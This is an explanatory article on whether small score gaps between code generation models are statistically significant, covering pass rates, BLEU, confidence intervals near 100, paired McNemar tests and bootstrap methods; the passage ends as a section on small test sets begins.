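# Statistical significance of small score differences between code generation models

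## What a one-point gap on a 0 to 100 score can mean

A code generation model takes a description of a programming task, usually in plain English, and writes code for it. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually a single number from 0 to 100, and a new model often leads an older one by only a point or two. Evtikhiev and Sokolov observed in *Out of the BLEU* (2022) that researchers would claim an improvement when a score rose from 29 to 30 and rarely check whether chance could explain the rise. A test of statistical significance checks this by calculating the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large.

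### Two kinds of score

A pass rate is the share of tasks for which a model's code passes every test, so a nearly correct answer gets no credit. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each task gives the model the opening line of a function and a short description of what the function should do. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, is closer to a programmer's daily work. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model sees the text of the issue and the code before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass both the tests that failed because of the issue and the tests that check that the rest of the code still works.

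A model can answer the same task differently each time, so Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per task. If c of n answers to a task pass, they estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, and then average over the tasks. For k = 1 this shrinks to c/n, the plain share of answers that pass. The choice of k matters a great deal. Codex, the OpenAI model in that paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per task and 70.2% with a hundred. "Pass rate" from here on means pass@1, times 100.

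A text-similarity score needs no tests, and nobody runs the code. It compares the generated code with a reference solution and rises with the overlap. The most common one, BLEU, came from machine translation, where Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it in 2002. Its unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens (words or symbols). For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where a repeated n-gram counts no more often than the reference contains it. Because of that cap, a candidate that consists of the word "the" seven times gets 2 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat", and not 7 out of 7. With c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference:

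```
BLEU = 100 × BP × exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) / 4]
BP   = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)
```

The exponential is the geometric mean of the four shares. BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, a candidate of two matching words could look perfect. Suppose the four shares are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the candidate is 90% as long as the reference. The geometric mean is 0.49, the penalty is 0.895 and BLEU is 43.8. If the candidate is instead 92% as long, with the same four shares, BLEU is 44.9. So a one-point lead in BLEU can come from slightly longer output that is otherwise no closer to the reference.

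For a whole benchmark, BLEU pools the n-gram counts from all the answers before calculating precision. The result is therefore not the average of the individual answers' scores, and longer answers weigh more.

ChrF compares runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, whereas BLEU compares tokens. It combines precision (the share of the candidate's runs that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's runs that occur in the candidate), giving recall more weight. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) adds program structure. Its score is a weighted sum of ordinary BLEU, a count of single tokens in which keywords such as "return" weigh five times as much as the rest, and the shares of the reference's syntax tree and data flow (which variable gets its value from which) that the candidate reproduces.

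The choice of weights can move the score by more than a point. With equal weights, a worked example from Ren and colleagues scores 69.7. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the formula with weights of 0.1 for each of the two token counts and 0.4 for each of the two structural parts, which would give the same snippet 66.5.

Until about 2022, researchers usually scored generated code by its text similarity to a reference answer. In 2020, Ren and colleagues called n-gram matching the most popular method, and a year later Chen and colleagues wrote that evaluators "predominantly" matched answers against a reference. Evtikhiev and Sokolov list thirteen papers and models from 2016 to 2022, ten of which had a BLEU score.

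Pass rates have since become the usual measure, mainly because programs with quite different text can do the same job. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the "de facto standard", and *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized". A literature review, *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), found that 29 of 52 studies used HumanEval. The older scores still appear as secondary measures. For example, *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) leads with pass@1 and pass@5 and also reports CodeBLEU.

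### What one task is worth

When a model gives one answer per task, its pass rate moves in steps of 100 divided by the number of tasks. The table gives the step for HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified, Hearthstone and SWE-Bench Pro. In Hearthstone, the model writes Python classes for the cards of a computer game. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and its public part has 731 tasks according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

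| Benchmark | Tasks | Points per task | Tasks in a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearthstone (test part) | 66 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.20 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 0.14 | 7.3 |

Two models with one run each on HumanEval cannot differ by exactly one point, because a one-task difference is 0.6 points and a two-task difference is 1.2. Hearthstone is usually scored with BLEU, so the rough equivalent of one task is the amount the average rises when one answer goes from zero to a perfect score. A one-point lead on Hearthstone is smaller than that amount.

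Points are also easy to confuse with relative change. A one-point rise from 70 to 71 is a relative rise of 1.4%, while one from 10 to 11 is a relative rise of 10%. A rise from 95 to 96 is a relative rise of only about 1%, but it removes a fifth of the remaining failures. If an announcement gives only "10% better" for a model that used to score 10, the new score could be 11 or 20.

### Chance error in a small example

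*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have given A a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error, here √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, or 5 points. The gap between two scores includes the chance errors in both. If A and B had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, which is more than three times B's 2-point lead.

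The p-value is the probability of a gap of at least 2 points, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. Here it is about 0.8. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which would require a gap of about 14 points with this standard error.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, here from 12 points in A's favour to 16 in B's. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the 95% is how often intervals built this way would contain the true gap over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

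Power is the probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size. If B were truly 2 points better, the result would be significant about 6 times in 100, compared with 5 times in 100 if the models were equal, so the test is nearly useless for a gap of this size. The true gap would have to be about 20 points for the test to reach 80% power.

As Greenland and colleagues explain, the calculation behind the p-value of 0.8 assumes that A and B are equal, so it cannot also give an 80% probability that they are. Two models with different training are almost certainly not exactly equal, whatever the p-value. A high p-value also does not show that the models are close. An interval from 12 points in favor of one model to 16 in favor of the other is compatible with a large lead for either.

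The same misreading probably does more harm when p is small, because people then take p = 0.05 to mean a 5% chance that the gap is luck. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 changes to a model, of which 100 help and 900 do nothing, and tests each one at the 0.05 threshold with 50% power. The tests will flag 50 of the useful changes and 45 of the useless ones, so nearly half of the significant results are flukes. Training in statistics does not seem to prevent the error. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found misunderstandings in every group.

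A one-point gap can still be meaningful if it is large relative to its standard error. In 2002, Papineni and colleagues compared two translation systems that scored 8.3 and 9.3 BLEU on 500 sentences. To test whether the order would hold on another 500 sentences, they split the original set into 20 blocks and scored both systems on each block. The average lead was 3.4 times its standard error, and 1.7 times would have been enough for significance. For code, however, Evtikhiev and colleagues found that gaps under two points were often not significant.

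### From a higher score to a better model

Even a significant gap covers only part of the way from "B scored one point more than A" to "B is the better model". The inference rests on five premises:

1. The gap would recur on a new run of both models over the same tasks.
2. The gap would recur on other tasks of the same kind.
3. Both models worked under the same conditions.
4. Nobody picked this result out of many.
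5. The score tracks the quality of the code.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Chen and colleagues show one HumanEval task that Codex solves on 90% of attempts and another that it solves on 17%. With tasks like the second, the result of a single run is partly luck. B's one-point lead may therefore disappear in a new run, even if the tasks are a perfectly fair sample and the two models' long-run averages would compare the same way on any other set.

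Wang's true-or-false questions illustrate the reverse. If each model always gives the same answer to a given question, a new run reproduces the 52 to 50 result exactly, but B's lead still depends on which 100 questions were in the set. That dependence disappears only when the benchmark contains every task that anyone cares about, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public.

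Test conditions differ most when models work on whole software projects, because each model then runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds results back to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that switching scaffolds alone can change GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%. If A and B ran in different scaffolds, B's lead may be due to the scaffold even if it recurs on every run and on new tasks.

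Choosing which results to publish can mislead readers even when the gap is real. Suppose B leads A on one benchmark and trails on nine, and B's developer publishes only the first result. The lead is real and repeatable, but it is poor evidence that B is the better model. Selection also makes the p-value unreliable, because its calculation assumes that nobody chose the result for its size. Greenland and colleagues point out that presenting only the analyses with small p-values can produce a set of small p-values even when there is no effect.

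A gap can also come from the score itself. In another example from Ren and colleagues, a candidate differs from the reference only in one variable's name. The code is correct, yet its BLEU score is at least 24 points below 100. A model that happened to name variables the way the reference solutions do would lead on BLEU in every run and on every sample of tasks, even if its code were no better.

Pass rates have a similar weakness, because the tests can be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so many valid solutions fail. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but retracted the recommendation after a later audit, in which it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks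 were broken. Thirty percent of the public part is about 220 tasks, while a one-point lead there is a difference of about seven tasks.

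## How the ends of the scale affect the size of the error

In Wang's example, a model that gets half of 100 questions right has a standard error of 5 points. For a model that gets 98 right, the standard error is only about 1.4 points, because nearly every question has the same outcome. A two-point gap can therefore be well within the chance error in the middle of the scale but close to significant near the top.

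### The standard error of a pass rate

Score a task 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and let p be the model's true pass rate as a fraction. The variance is the average squared distance from p. A pass lies 1 − p away and happens with probability p, while a failure lies p away and happens with probability 1 − p. Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

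```
variance of one task = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)
standard error       = 100 × √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The true p is unknown, so evaluators use the observed pass rate instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for pass/fail benchmarks.

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Standard error, 164 tasks | Standard error, 500 tasks |
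|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 3.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 70 | 0.21 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

A pass rate of 2% has the same standard error as one of 98%. The error hardly changes between 50% and 70%, so the pass rate affects it mostly for very weak and very strong models.

Suppose two models attempt separate sets of 500 tasks. If they score 50% and 52%, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so the 2-point lead is 0.6 standard errors. If they score 96% and 98%, the standard error is 1.1 points and the same lead is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Testing both models on the same tasks and using a paired comparison would usually reduce both standard errors.

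### Scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 100

A text-similarity score can give a task 37 or 82, so its mean does not fix its variance. It does set an upper limit. For any score x between 0 and 100, x² is at most 100x, and the two are equal only when x is 0 or 100. Averaging over the tasks, with m for the mean score:

```
mean of x² ≤ 100m
variance   = (mean of x²) − m² ≤ 100m − m² = m(100 − m)
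```

For a mean score of m, the variance across tasks reaches its maximum, m(100 − m), only if every task scores 0 or 100. Pass/fail scoring therefore gives the highest variance for a given mean.

Models with the same mean score can have different standard errors, so a reader can't tell the size of the error from the mean alone. For example, three models could each average 50 on 500 tasks. If the first scores exactly 50 on every task, its variance and standard error are zero, and as far as these results show, it would score 50 on other tasks of the same kind. If the second scores 0 on half the tasks and 100 on the other half, its variance is 2,500 and its standard error is 2.2 points. If the third model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, its variance is 833 and its standard error is 1.3 points.

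For fractional scores, the standard error should come from the spread of the individual task scores. Miller points out that Meta used the pass/fail formula for all scores in its Llama 3 report, even fractional ones, which tends to make the error bars too wide. BLEU needs a different method because it is not an average of task scores.

The limit on the standard deviation of individual scores is tight only when the mean is near 0 or 100. With a mean of 98, the standard deviation cannot be above 14 points. With a mean of 30, a more typical BLEU score, the limit is 46 points, which is too loose to be very informative.

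### Intervals near the top of the scale

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, assumes that chance errors follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. It works well when there are plenty of both passes and failures, but it is unreliable near 100. A model that solves 162 of HumanEval's 164 tasks scores 98.8, and its normal interval runs from 97.1 to 100.5, although no pass rate can exceed 100. A model that solves all 164 has a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100, even though passing 164 tasks doesn't prove that it never fails.

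Overshooting does not go away on larger benchmarks. From a condition that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give for it, one can work out that the interval passes 100 whenever a model has one, two or three failures, on any benchmark of 14 tasks or more. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.)

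Three other methods avoid both problems.

The Wilson interval also relies on a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error at each candidate true rate instead of at the observed one. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observation. For a perfect score on HumanEval, a true rate of 97.7 is the lowest that survives: its standard error is 1.17 points, and 100 lies 2.29 points above it, which is 1.96 times as much. With q for the observed rate as a fraction and z = 1.96, the limits are

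```
[ q + z²/2n ± z√( q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
```

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. It excludes a true pass rate if a model with that rate would have less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as high as the observed score, or less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as low. A model with a true pass rate of 97.8% would pass all 164 tasks with probability 0.978¹⁶⁴, or about 2.5%, so the interval for a perfect score starts at 97.8%.

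The beta-binomial interval is Bayesian. Its prior is that every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After s passes and f failures, the updated distribution of the pass rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Method | 162 of 164 | 164 of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.1 to 100.5 | 100 to 100 |
| Wilson | 95.7 to 99.7 | 97.7 to 100 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 95.7 to 99.9 | 97.8 to 100 |
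| Beta-binomial | 95.7 to 99.6 | 97.8 to 99.98 |

The three alternatives nearly agree, and all of them extend lower than the normal interval. The interval in the last cell leaves out the score the model got, because the method cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end. Taking the most probable 95% instead would give 98.2 to 100.

A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better than another, which a p-value cannot. If we treat the two results as independent and use the uniform prior, the model that solved 164 tasks has an 88% probability of a higher true pass rate than the one that solved 162. For models that solved 84 and 82, the same two-task lead gives only 59%. These probabilities depend on the prior, and one that gave more weight to similar pass rates would move both figures closer to 50%.

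### When the normal interval is good enough

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. Bowyer and colleagues measured it by simulation, using 100 true pass rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short. Wilson and beta-binomial intervals stayed close to 95%, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

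The beta-binomial interval had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, though this problem shrank fairly quickly with more data.

An average over all pass rates also hides how large the error is at the ends of the scale. For a model with a true pass rate of 98% on a benchmark of 164 tasks, the binomial distribution gives a coverage of 84% for the normal interval and 95% for Wilson. Almost all of the normal interval's misses occur when the model fails at most one task, which happens 16% of the time and puts the entire interval above 98%. Even with 500 tasks, the normal interval's coverage is only 93%.

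The coverage of the normal interval can also change sharply with a small change in the true rate. With 164 tasks and a true rate of 98.2 instead of 98.0, coverage is back at 95%, because the interval for a single failure now just reaches the true value. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called this behaviour "chaotic" and warned against trusting the usual textbook rules for when the normal interval is safe. For small samples, they recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior.

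Later work supports the criticism for scores near the ends of the scale. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated pass rates from 2% to 98% on sets of 15 to 100 items. The normal interval covered the true rate 83% of the time on average, and 17% of the time in the worst combination of pass rate and set size. The Wilson interval's coverage averaged 95% and never fell below 91%. When Arawjo drew small subsets from real benchmark results, the normal interval did better, covering the true rate 85% of the time with 15 items and 95% with 100.

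For fractional scores, Arawjo recommends calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, which keeps it between 0 and 100. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about comparing two models on the same items, and finds that their Bayesian method for this comparison gets worse beyond about 125 items.

Normal intervals can be accurate with much smaller task sets when scores are in the middle of the scale. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) took 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that had solved between 10% and 90% of the 500 tasks, and repeatedly drew 40 tasks at random. Intervals based on those 40 tasks contained the submission's score on all 500 95% of the time. This test slightly favored the intervals, because scores vary less across samples of 40 from a fixed 500 tasks than from an unlimited supply. Coverage fell to 83% when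 all 40 tasks came from a single software project, so the result also depends on sampling from a mix of projects.

"A few hundred" is therefore a poor cutoff. Forty tasks can be enough for a model that solves half of them, and 500 can be too few for one that solves 98%. Bowyer and colleagues say they worded their title to avoid suggesting a fixed threshold. They make a stronger, practical argument that the better methods are just as easy to use and lose nothing on large benchmarks. For 250 passes out of 500, the Wilson and normal intervals both run from 45.6% to 54.4%. Standard software such as SciPy includes the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, as does *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a library for comparing language models. There seems to be little reason to use the normal interval for a single pass rate.

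### Whether a point is worth the same everywhere

A rise in pass rate from 50% to 52% seems minor, while a rise from 96% to 98% halves the failures. Whether the second is the bigger improvement depends on the measure. One measure is the failure ratio, which is the new failure rate divided by the old one. Another is the odds ratio, which is the new odds divided by the old, where the odds are the pass rate divided by the failure rate.

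| Rise | Points | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 2.04 |
| 50 to 52 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 90 to 92 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 96 to 98 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.04 |

Points measure how many tasks a model solves, and in every row the better model solves 20 more tasks out of 1,000. If each solved task saves a programmer an hour, the four rises each save 20 hours.

The failure ratio is a suitable measure when the main costs come from failures. A programmer who must find and repair each failure has half as much work after the score rises from 96 to 98, but only 4% less after it rises from 50 to 52. The ratio is also informative when every step of a long job must succeed. With 20 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 96% of the time finishes 44% of jobs, while a model that succeeds 98% of the time finishes 67%. At 50% or 52% per step, a model finishes almost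 no jobs. The failure ratio is nearly useless at the bottom of the scale, where doubling the score from 2 to 4 barely changes it.

Odds ratios treat both ends of the scale alike, which makes them more suitable for comparing gains on an easy and a hard benchmark. They also show why progress in points slows down near the top. Doubling the odds raises a model's score from 50% to 66.7%, from 90% to 94.7%, or from 98% to 99.0%. But people easily misread odds ratios, because doubling the odds of success roughly doubles the number of successes only when success is rare.

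However, failure ratios near the top of the scale depend on very few tasks. On 500 tasks, scores of 96 and 98 mean 20 failures and 10. Assuming separate sets of tasks again, the usual 95% interval for the failure ratio (calculated on the log scale) runs from 0.24 to 1.06. The data are therefore compatible with a three-quarters reduction in failures and also with no reduction. "Half as many failures" sounds much more impressive than "two points better", but both describe the same evidence, so anyone reporting the ratio should also give both failure counts.

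### Saturated tasks and ceilings below 100

As models approach the top of the scale, fewer tasks distinguish them. A task that both models always solve, or both always fail, adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't help show which model is better.

Suppose models A and B each attempt 500 tasks once. Both solve 395 and both fail 60. Of the other 45, A alone solves 20 and B alone solves 25, so A scores 83% and B scores 84%. If the benchmark had contained only those 45 tasks, the scores would have been 44.4% and 55.6%, and B's lead would have been 11 points instead of one. The evidence about which model is better is the same in both cases, because a paired test examines only the split of 25 tasks to 20. The other 455 tasks show how rarely the models differ, which helps to show how much the difference matters in ordinary use.

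Two models can both pass a task once even if the task is not saturated. If A solves it on 60% of attempts and B on 90%, both will often pass in a single run, and only repeated attempts would show the difference. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for models that work through a computer's command line, therefore counts a task as saturated only when every model of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Its version 4.0 dropped two tasks because they were saturated. Five passes from one model alone would be weak evidence, with a Wilson interval from 57% to 100%, so the rule relies on results from many models.

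The practical maximum can also be well below 100, because every honest solution fails a task whose tests reject correct code. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found material flaws in about 82 tasks. If all 82 rejected correct code, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6. Probably not all of them do, so the maximum may be higher.

A ceiling like this distorts the failure ratio. If the maximum is 84, a model that goes from 80 to 82 has halved its avoidable failures, but its published failure rate falls by only a tenth. The standard error is also misleading. At a score of 83.6 on 500 tasks, the formula gives 1.7 points, but two models that both solve every sound task and fail every broken one will tie on any set of tasks given to both.

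## Testing a gap when both models attempt the same tasks

Suppose model A solves 350 of 500 tasks and model B solves 360, with one run each. Their scores are 70 and 72, with standard errors of 2.05 and 2.01 points. If the models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.05² + 2.01²), or 2.87 points. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, 2 / 2.87 = 0.70. Significance at the 0.05 level requires a z-score of at least 1.96, so B's lead looks like noise.

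But the models attempted the same 500 tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy ones, both scores go up and the gap hardly changes. The figure of 2.87 points includes this shared variation twice, once for each model, although most of it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

### The paired standard error

Let A and B stand for the two models' results on a task, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The variance of the difference is

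```
Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)
```

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to solve the same tasks. For pass/fail results, it equals the share of tasks that both solve minus the share that both would solve if their successes were independent (here 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.504). Miller expects it to be positive even for unrelated models, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. An unpaired test leaves this term out.

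There is no need to calculate the covariance separately. Take the difference d = B − A on each task and treat the 500 differences like any other set of scores:

```
paired standard error = 100 × √( Var(d) / n )
z = gap in points / paired standard error
```

Now let a be the number of tasks that only A solves and b the number that only B solves. Then d is −1 on a tasks, 1 on b tasks and 0 on all the others, so

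```
Var(d) = (a + b)/n − ((b − a)/n)²
z ≈ (b − a) / √(a + b)
```

The short formula for z works in this example because the squared term is only 0.0004. The formula uses only the discordant tasks, those that one model solves and the other fails. In the table below, the scores are 70 and 72 in every row, and only the number of discordant tasks changes.

| Only A solves | Only B solves | Both solve | Correlation | Paired standard error | z | Exact p-value |
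|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 108 | 252 | 0 | 2.87 points | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 50 | 310 | 0.56 | 1.90 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 22 | 338 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 12 | 348 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 0.013 |

The top row shows the case the unpaired test assumes, where the models' successes are unrelated, so A alone solves about 98 tasks and B alone solves about 108. When the counts are 40 and 50, B solves slightly more than half of the tasks that only one model solves, which could easily happen by chance. When they are 2 and 12, B solves nearly all of those tasks, which is fairly strong evidence that B is better, even though the gap is still two points.

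A reader can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone. If the models solve 350 and 360 tasks, the numbers of tasks that only one model solved could be anything from 0 and 10 (z = 3.2) to 140 and 150 (z = 0.6). The test requires task-by-task results, or at least the correlation between the two models' results, which Miller recommends publishing. The paired standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores.

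Wang measured the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, it is about the same as the standard error of a single model's score, which makes it smaller than the unpaired standard error by a factor of about √2. For two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, pairing lowers the lead needed for significance from 11 points to 8. Averaging over several runs per model can lower it much further.

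### Counting only the disagreements

The exact p-values in the table come from McNemar's test, which is a sign test on the discordant tasks. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a study of whether a second model's review improves generated code, calls a discordant task a "fix" if it passes only with the review and a "regression" if it passes only without it.

If two models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any discordant task. The number of tasks B wins then behaves like the number of heads in a + b tosses of a fair coin. If B wins 12 of 14, the probability of at least 12 heads is (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴, or 0.65%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in A's favor gives p = 0.013.

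The coin-toss calculation also means that a lead must be at least six tasks to be significant on any benchmark. Even if B solves everything that A solves and five tasks more, p is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. A one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is five tasks, so with one run per model it cannot be significant by this test. On HumanEval, six tasks is 3.7 points. A lead of ten tasks, as in the example, is significant only if the models disagree on 20 tasks or fewer.

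*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact McNemar test to each pair of neighbors among the top thirty entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of July 2026. The median gap was one task, and the median number of tasks that only one of the two systems solved was 61. With 61 such tasks, a system would need a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, for the gap to be significant. None of the 29 gaps was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.545.

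Removing the tasks that the leading models all solve or all fail does not make neighboring models easier to distinguish. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that still divided the top twenty, the spread between first and thirtieth grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighboring pair differed significantly. Significant differences are easier to detect with more tasks and a wider range of ability. On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, the test separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs. The median gap there was 42 tasks, or less than two points.

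Pairing can also determine whether a reported difference is significant. *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) compares two rules for choosing a fixed number of repository excerpts to give the model Qwen3.6-27B with each SWE-bench issue. The model solved 9.2% of 499 tasks under one rule and 12.8% under the other. An unpaired test gives z = 1.8, just short of significance. But of the 48 tasks the model solved under only one rule, 33 were solved under the better rule, and an exact paired test gives p = 0.013.

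Pairing also works for measures other than pass or fail. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares the cost of coding agents task by task, and several of its main comparisons became significant only after pairing. A few extremely expensive tasks can dominate an average cost, so the study uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the size of each difference with its rank.

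A paired test requires a result from both models on every task, but runs can crash or time out. Liu and colleagues count a missing result as a failure. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* drops any task on which one of its six conditions failed to produce a valid result, which leaves 116 tasks. Dropping tasks seems riskier, because if a model often times out on hard tasks, those failures would not count against it.

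### Resampling for scores that are not averages

None of these formulas works directly for BLEU, because BLEU pools counts over all answers instead of averaging task scores. For example, if 9 of 10 tokens match in a short snippet and 45 of 90 in a long one, the average of the two shares is 70%, but the pooled share is 54%. Scoring each snippet separately doesn't work well either, because a single snippet often has no matching run of four tokens and so scores zero.

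Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed a method that avoids the need for a formula. The paired bootstrap imitates the drawing of new test sets by redrawing from the one at hand:

1. For every snippet and both models, store the counts that go into BLEU (matching n-grams, total n-grams and lengths).
2. Draw as many snippets as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
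3. Calculate both models' BLEU on this draw and record the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form a confidence interval for the gap, and the gap is significant if the interval excludes zero.

Both models must get the same draw each time, or the comparison is no longer paired. Koehn's rule was slightly more lenient than step 5. A system counted as better if it won 95% of the draws, which is a one-sided test. The equivalent two-sided test requires 97.5%.

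The other common method is approximate randomization. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, recommended randomization tests for language processing after finding that many common tests wrongly assumed independence and so missed real differences. Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, applied the method to machine translation:

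1. Calculate the actual gap between the two models' BLEU scores, ignoring its sign.
2. For each snippet, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two models' outputs.
3. Recalculate both scores and the gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times and let c be the number of shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the actual one.
5. The p-value is (c + 1) / (R + 1).

If the models are equivalent, either could have produced any given output, so the model labels are arbitrary. The 66 Hearthstone snippets give 2⁶⁶ ways to swap the labels, far too many to try, so the test samples swaps at random.

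The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the gap, but its results are wrong if the test set is not representative of all tasks of its kind. Approximate randomization does not need a representative test set, because it tests only whether the two models' outputs are interchangeable. It gives no interval, and strictly speaking it supports no conclusion about other tasks.

Riezler and Maxwell also argued that the bootstrap was too quick to find differences. They compared a translation system with five variants that should have been equivalent to it, using NIST, a relative of BLEU, and got much smaller p-values from the bootstrap. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, spotted a flaw in this comparison. The published bootstrap procedure counted extreme results in one direction only, while the randomization procedure counted both. Doubling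 the bootstrap's p-values makes them comparable:

| Variant | Randomization | Bootstrap, as published | Bootstrap, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Graham and colleagues left open whether the flaw was only in the printed procedure. The doubled values fit so well that the flaw was probably in the experiment too.

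They then ran corrected tests on all 66 pairs of 12 Spanish-to-English systems. For BLEU, the paired bootstrap, another form of bootstrap and approximate randomization gave the same significance results for every pair at thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, so the choice between them seems to matter very little. SacreBLEU, a program for calculating BLEU, has offered both bootstrap resampling and approximate randomization since version 2.0, according to *Statistical significance testing* (2020).

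### Small test sets

To test the paired bootstrap, Koehn scored translation systems on 30,000 sentences, treated those scores as correct, and then split the sentences into smaller test sets. The table shows how often the bootstrap found a significant difference on the smaller sets for four pairs of systems. It lists separately any significant results that favored the worse system.

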